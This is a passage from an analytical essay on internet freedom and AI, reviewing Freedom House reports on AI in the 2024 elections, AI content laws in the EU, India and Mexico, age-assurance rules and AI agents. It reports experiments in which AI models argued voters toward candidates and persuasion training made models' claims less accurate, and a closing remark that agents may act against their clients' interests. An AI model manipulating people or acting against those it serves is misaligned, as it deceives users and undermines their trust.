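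Indonesia took the opposite approach. Its election agency, communications regulator and police set up a joint desk to find "illegal" content and ask platforms to remove it, so regulators and police rather than judges decided what was illegal. The communications regulator had previously used broad definitions of illegality against LGBT+ content and criticism of Islam.

These criteria show whether a policy is likely to be abused, but not whether it leaves voters better informed, which the authors said they couldn't yet establish. In South Africa, for example, DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024) found that false and misleading claims still circulated widely, though generative AI played only a limited part. After the vote, the uMkhonto weSizwe Party paid influencers to spread the unfounded claim that the election had been stolen, according to research cited in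 Vesteinsson and Baker's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025).

### Did AI change the 2024 elections?

Independent reviews mostly support Freedom House's 2024 judgement. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an analysis for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in a database compiled by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, apparently to improve their materials in 19 of them. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to any of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

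Cheap fakes, which use ordinary editing or staging, were also far more common than AI-generated ones. A US count by the News Literacy Project found seven times as many, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. The 2023 Freedom House essay describes a cheap fake from Turkey, a video spliced from existing clips that falsely showed an outlawed Kurdish militant group backing the opposition's presidential candidate. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called the video substantially true, though he seemed to accept that someone may have doctored it.

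Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People seek out claims that fit what they already believe and care little about production quality, so additional fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. AI lowers the cost of creating misinformation but not of distributing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates are less persuasive for large volumes of content. In January 2024, a street magician cloned Joe Biden's voice for a robocall telling people in New Hampshire not to vote. He said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A voice impersonator might have charged $200. The difference hardly matters for one recording, but at those rates 1,000 different recordings would cost $1,000 with AI and $200,000 with an impersonator. The real disagreement between Kapoor and Narayanan's view and the 2023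 essay is over whether anyone would listen to the other 999. Governments with large commentator networks are the most likely to find listeners, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their account may fit best where evenly matched parties compete in close, polarised races. Rwanda and Belarus do not have such races.

Other counts are also small. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by an international scientific panel, draws on 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, or about four per country. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* overstates the problem by describing all 215 as deepfake disinformation. According to IPIE's press release *Global Trend of Widespread Role of GenAI in National Elections in 2024* (2025), the database covers every reported political use, including voter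 targeting. It leaves out unreported uses, though, and journalists notice a deepfake of a president more readily than thousands of dull AI-generated comments.

People running influence operations seem to have reached a similar view of what worked. In August 2024, Microsoft's threat analysts observed that many had gone back to simple edits and false captions (Atlantic Council, 2024). International IDEA's *AI and Information Integrity* (2025), however, found an "uneven but expanding" use of AI in the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico, both to mislead voters and to engage them.

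Experiments give more reason for concern about conversations with AI models than about fake videos. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published trials in *Nature* that randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model arguing for one of two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Effects in Canada and Poland in 2025 were around 10 points. In *Science* the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made their claims less accurate.

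These are large effects for political messages, but the participants had agreed to hold a conversation, while a propagandist must first get a voter to start one. The studies are therefore compatible with the finding that AI had little visible effect in 2024, but they make that finding a poor guide to elections in which many voters ask chatbots about the candidates, especially where a government controls the chatbots.

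### Manipulation since 2024

In the 2025 edition, Vesteinsson and Baker found that, of the index's 21 indicators, the one on manipulation of online information had declined the most over 15 years. They attributed this mainly to paid commenters, automated accounts and pressure on online media to follow the government's line. The decline was well under way before generative AI tools existed. Bahrain had progovernment trolls in 2011, Malaysia's ruling coalition had a "cyber army" in 2012, and Ethiopia's government was secretly paying bloggers in 2014. AI therefore can't be the main cause of the decline, though it may be making it harder to reverse.

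By 2025, the adoption that the 2023 essay predicted was easier to see. Before Ghana's December 2024 election, a network of bots posted messages written with ChatGPT in support of the ruling New Patriotic Party, which lost. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025, influencers and commenters linked to the Indian and Pakistani governments posted so much inflammatory AI-generated content that it drowned out reliable news. The danger in that case was public pressure for war between two nuclear-armed states.

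A count of deceptive deepfakes would also miss some newer material. WITNESS's *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2026), filed with the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes AI-generated videos of fathers and husbands going to die at the front, posted on a Hungarian Facebook page called "Not our war". A viewer could know the scenes were invented and still fear the politicians the videos targeted. Platforms may also be doing less to prepare for such campaigns. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology urged them to renew the election safety commitments they had made in 2024.

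Authorities in at least one place have backed the liar's dividend with detentions. Vesteinsson reported in 2026 that authorities in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí had detained two online journalists that May, apparently for covering a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. The detentions went further than Thiagarajan's response, since he could only ask people to disbelieve a recording.

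## Rules for AI, from the 2023 recommendations to the laws of 2026

Authorities in San Luis Potosí detained the two journalists under a new law on AI-generated content. Freedom House had been asking governments for AI laws since 2023, but it wanted them to restrain the state as well as companies.

In Freedom House's 2023 essay, Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson argued that governments had relied for too long on technology companies to regulate themselves. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed experts on trust and safety, human rights and regional politics, and stopped reporting to Lumen, a public database of government removal orders. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and Twitch also cut teams that worked on elections, AI ethics or content moderation. OpenAI had proposed using ChatGPT to moderate posts and help write the rules, which Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson thought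 needed human judgement.

The US government was meanwhile relying on voluntary safety commitments, which it obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. The essay called them a starting point that needed "meaningful oversight". The layoffs support this view, since a company that can dismiss its election team to save money can also drop a voluntary promise. But the failure of self-regulation doesn't show that governments would do better, and the essay also counted 22 countries whose laws push platforms towards automated censorship.

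### Present harms and future catastrophe

Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson also said that debate about existential risks from future AI should not overshadow the damage to internet freedom today. They gave this point one sentence, but there is a stronger case for it. Lawmakers have little time and few technical staff. A law aimed at catastrophe would probably cover only the most powerful models and miss the old, simple software that finds copies of a banned documentary. Companies may prefer to discuss distant dangers because that costs less than an audit this year. Lawmakers can also check whether a rule about present harm has worked.

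In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, answered this type of objection. They argued that society can work on both problems, just as it researches several diseases at once, and that present harms can grow into future ones. For example, mass surveillance could eventually help a totalitarian government become impossible to remove. On that view, Freedom House is documenting an early stage of one of the catastrophes the paper describes.

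In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

Legislators' time is more limited than readers' concern, though, and in 2026 they spent a lot of it on frontier models, the most advanced ones. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) records that 20 governments and the EU adopted a call for control of such models in September. But governments were also passing laws against AI impersonation and sexual imagery, so work on frontier models doesn't seem to have prevented work on these laws.

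### What Freedom House asked for in 2023

Freedom House recommends requiring independent audits and human rights impact assessments, which examine whose rights a system could harm and how. It says governments should clearly explain to people how automated systems are being used and provide a way to appeal. Companies should not let software remove posts without the chance of meaningful human review. Judges should decide whether a post is illegal, and regulators should have enough money and expertise to enforce the rules.

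Freedom House also asked for data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the personal information needed for a specific purpose. It wanted the EU to ban AI in facial recognition, real-time biometric identification and predictive policing, which uses data to predict crimes or who will commit them.

The report said companies should label AI-made media with a cryptographic signature. Typically, the program that makes an image attaches a record of its origin and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the image or the record. But taking a screenshot often removes the record, and a propagandist can use a program that doesn't sign its output. A valid signature is still good evidence of where an item came from, but people can infer almost nothing from its absence. Signing genuine recordings might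 help more, because politicians would find them harder to dismiss, though a record that identifies the camera could expose the person who used it.

### What happened to the specific requests

| Request in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US executive order with rights protections | Biden signed one in October 2023; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Federal law based on rights | Congress has not passed one |
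| Federal Election Commission (FEC) rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertising | The FEC declined to write one in September 2024 |
| EU labels for AI-made media | In force since August 2026 |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessments | In the AI Act, but postponed to December 2027 |
| EU bans on facial recognition, predictive policing and real-time biometric identification | Partial bans since February 2025 |

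Some of what Freedom House wanted from the executive order remained after Trump cancelled it. His administration's April 2025 guidance still requires federal agencies to carry out impact assessments and offer appeals for "high-impact" uses of AI. Another president could cancel that guidance just as easily. Freedom House had made the same point about Biden's order on commercial spyware, and wanted Congress to turn that order into permanent law.

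Congress has done less. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which has become law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which is narrower, makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Vesteinsson called it an important step, but reported that civil society groups worry its removal process, in effect since May 2026, lacks safeguards against false reports.

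The FEC issued an interpretation, rather than a new rule, that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly stops a campaign from pretending to speak for its opponent, so it might not cover an attack advertisement that a candidate runs under their own name with a fake video of the opponent confessing to a crime.

The EU came much closer to what Freedom House wanted. The AI Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). Companies must mark AI-generated output in machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, gave companies a few extra months to start marking output from systems already on the market.

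The Omnibus did more damage to the rights assessments. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The assessments, which mainly apply to public bodies and companies that provide public services, will be required from December 2027.

The bans have large exceptions. Police may not use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime, but they may forecast where crimes will happen. With authorisation, they may use real-time facial recognition in public to look for abduction victims, terrorists or suspects in serious crimes. If they film a protest and run the faces through software the next day, the Act treats that as high-risk rather than forbidden, so the main restrictions don't apply until December 2027. The Omnibus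 added one ban, which began to apply this month, on AI apps that produce fake nude images of people.

Independent audits have advanced under a different law. In August 2026, as Buza and Vaithyanathan also note, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Services with that status must assess risks to fundamental rights every year and pay for an independent audit.

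### National AI projects in the 2025 essay

Vesteinsson and Baker returned to AI in "On the Horizon for Human Rights Online", the closing part of the 2025 essay, which discusses "AI sovereignty". This is the idea that a government should keep significant control over AI systems, data and computing infrastructure, in part by sponsoring its own language models. They accepted that governments have understandable economic and security reasons for this, and noted that many of the projects still depend on American or Chinese suppliers.

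Vesteinsson and Baker worried that a repressive state would build censorship into a model it sponsored. In early 2025, a government agency in Thailand, where the authorities heavily censor criticism of the monarchy, released Pathumma LLM, a model trained to "understand Thai context and culture". The two saw a risk that such projects would treat state censorship as part of the local culture. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it was designed to work even if the country were completely disconnected from the global internet. During an internet blackout, users would have little else to check the platform's answers against.

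They also worried about surveillance. The United Arab Emirates has a long history of monitoring human rights defenders, and US officials had scrutinised the country's leading AI company, G42, over apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms.

Most of this was a forecast. Vesteinsson and Baker did not report that Pathumma had refused a question about the monarchy, or that G42's AI had identified a dissident. The first claim would be easy to test by asking national and foreign models the same forbidden questions. Their better evidence was Freedom House's earlier finding that rules in China and Vietnam require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line. They recommended that suppliers of AI infrastructure assess a project's likely effect on human rights, and that governments develop safeguards with civil society. Brazilian groups were already pressing for this as their government planned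 to invest $4 billion in sovereign AI. In Freedom House's 2025 press release, Vesteinsson urged democracies to add such protections "at the earliest possible stages of development".

### India's deadline and Mexico's arrests

Vesteinsson's 2026 essay describes laws that are much narrower than the EU's. In February 2026 the UK extended a law against making or commissioning nonconsensual imagery to cover AI tools. It also investigated Grok, X's AI service, after X failed to remove such images, including some of children. Australia's online safety regulator said the country's under-16 age checks would apply to certain AI companies, particularly those offering "AI companions" that simulate friendship or romance. Vesteinsson thought these laws dealt with real problems but raised concerns about overreach in India and Mexico.

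India's rules of February 2026 require companies to put prominent labels on "synthetically generated information", which Vesteinsson considered a positive step. The rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content that the authorities flag, whether or not it was made with AI.

Suppose an official flags a cartoon mocking a minister at 11 p.m. on a Saturday. The old rule gave the platform 36 hours, until 11 a.m. on Monday, which was long enough for a lawyer to read the order and perhaps question it. The new rule gives it three hours, until 2 a.m. on Sunday, so whoever is on shift has to decide. The platform risks a penalty if it leaves the cartoon up, but only a complaint from the cartoonist if it deletes it. Hendrix and Jahangir reported that civil society groups expected platforms to remove legitimate journalism and satire for this reason.

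Vesteinsson gave no count of lawful posts removed because of the shorter deadline, so his argument relies on those incentives and on India's record, including its order against the BBC documentary. *Censorship by Uncertainty* (2026), by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, also treats takedowns as a continuing form of digital media censorship.

San Luis Potosí changed its penal code to ban the unauthorised use of AI to imitate someone's image or voice, and to make it a crime to spread AI-generated disinformation intentionally. Lawmakers included an exception for journalism, but the authorities arrested the two journalists anyway. The exception gives journalists little protection if it helps them only after an arrest. Even if the governor was right that AI had made the gang's video, that would not make a news report about the video fake.

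### Do the abuses count against regulation?

Both cases depart from what Freedom House had recommended. In India, officials rather than judges flag the posts. In San Luis Potosí, the authorities used criminal law in a dispute involving the governor's reputation. Freedom House can say that its safeguards were meant to prevent these abuses.

That defence is too easy, because if every abuse is blamed on missing safeguards, no abuse can count as evidence against regulation. San Luis Potosí had a safeguard, and it failed. Safeguards work only where police and courts respect them, and in many of the countries covered by *Freedom on the Net* neither do. A better test of a proposed power is how much harm the worst official likely to hold it could do. A duty to label passes fairly easily, since a wrongly labelled post stays online. India's three-hour deadline and San Luis Potosí's crime of AI disinformation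 fail the test.

Some free-speech researchers are more sceptical of AI content rules. In *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, Calvet-Bademunt (2026) accepts that governments should tackle harms such as sexualised images of children, but warns of "censorship masked as safety". He works at The Future of Free Speech, a Vanderbilt University think tank that has criticised South Korea's strict defamation laws, which also restrict AI-generated content. He and his colleagues studied 12 countries and regions and found that governments often control chatbots through existing laws, such as those on national security or anti-state propaganda. Many companies apply the same policies worldwide, so one country's rules can affect the answers people get in another.

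If old censorship laws already cover chatbots, a country doesn't protect speech merely by avoiding new AI laws, and even a well-written AI law won't help much while the old laws remain. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson accepted this in 2023, when they called for reform of censorship and surveillance laws alongside AI rules.

Freedom House and the free-speech critics are most likely to disagree about rules for AI in elections. In 2024 California banned certain deceptive AI content about candidates, and a man who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement sued. A federal judge struck down the law, AB 2839, on free-speech grounds in August 2025. Freedom House's proposed FEC rule would have covered only parties, committees and candidates, so it might have survived a similar challenge. But deepfakes had no visible effects in 2024, which makes any such restriction harder to justify.

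### Age assurance

Vesteinsson wrote far more about age assurance in 2026, meaning the methods websites use to estimate or verify a user's age. A platform can infer age from a person's behaviour, estimate it from a photo of their face, or ask for an identity document. At the launch, he said that every method ready for the market either processes sensitive information or relies on earlier mass data collection (Hendrix). Policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or introduced age-assurance requirements for social media or other non-pornographic content.

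These laws also affect adults because a platform can't tell who is under 16 without checking everyone's age. In October 2025 Discord, a social platform, disclosed a breach at a contractor that may have exposed 70,000 photos of identity documents. Users had submitted the photos to dispute Discord's estimates of their age.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect that December, and platforms had deleted about 5 million accounts by March 2026. The number of children affected is smaller, since one child may have accounts on several platforms. In one early survey, 85 percent of under-16s said they still used social media. In another, more than 60 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds said they did, and 57 percent of those said they had manipulated the age checks. So about a third of everyone in the second survey said they had manipulated the checks, and roughly another quarter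 said they still used social media without having to.

The danger is greater where the government runs the checks. In April 2026, Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would keep under-15s off social media and check ages only through e-Devlet, a state digital identity system. The bill would effectively tie every account to a real name in a country that routinely imprisons people for criticising President Erdoğan. It still lacked full approval at the end of May.

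Vesteinsson called the spread of these bans "the most significant live experiment in internet regulation in years". He considers child protection a legitimate aim, and in 2025 he and Baker recommended stronger default privacy settings for children, stricter data protection and more resources for investigating online abuse. Those measures would make platforms safer, but they wouldn't satisfy a parent who wants children off social media. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a minimum age of 15 for social networking and video-sharing accounts, even though France's Constitutional Council had found parts of a similar French bill unconstitutional a month earlier.

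### AI agents

The 2026 recommendation on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human intervention, is much vaguer than those of 2023. Freedom House urges policymakers to put internet freedom at the centre of decisions about agents, and to preserve open exchange and free expression as they adapt the internet to agents. Vesteinsson's essay states this as a principle without proposing a specific rule.

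In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) explain why AI agents might need different rules from other software. An agent stands between a person and the network, and like a human broker, it may act on incomplete information or against its client's interests. Komaitis and Chowdhury want a new layer of internet architecture that protects human agency.

If people read the news through agents, a government could pressure an agent's developer instead of the news sites. Websites might also start asking visitors to prove that they are human. If websites required identity documents as proof, adults could lose their anonymity on sites that have nothing to do with children.
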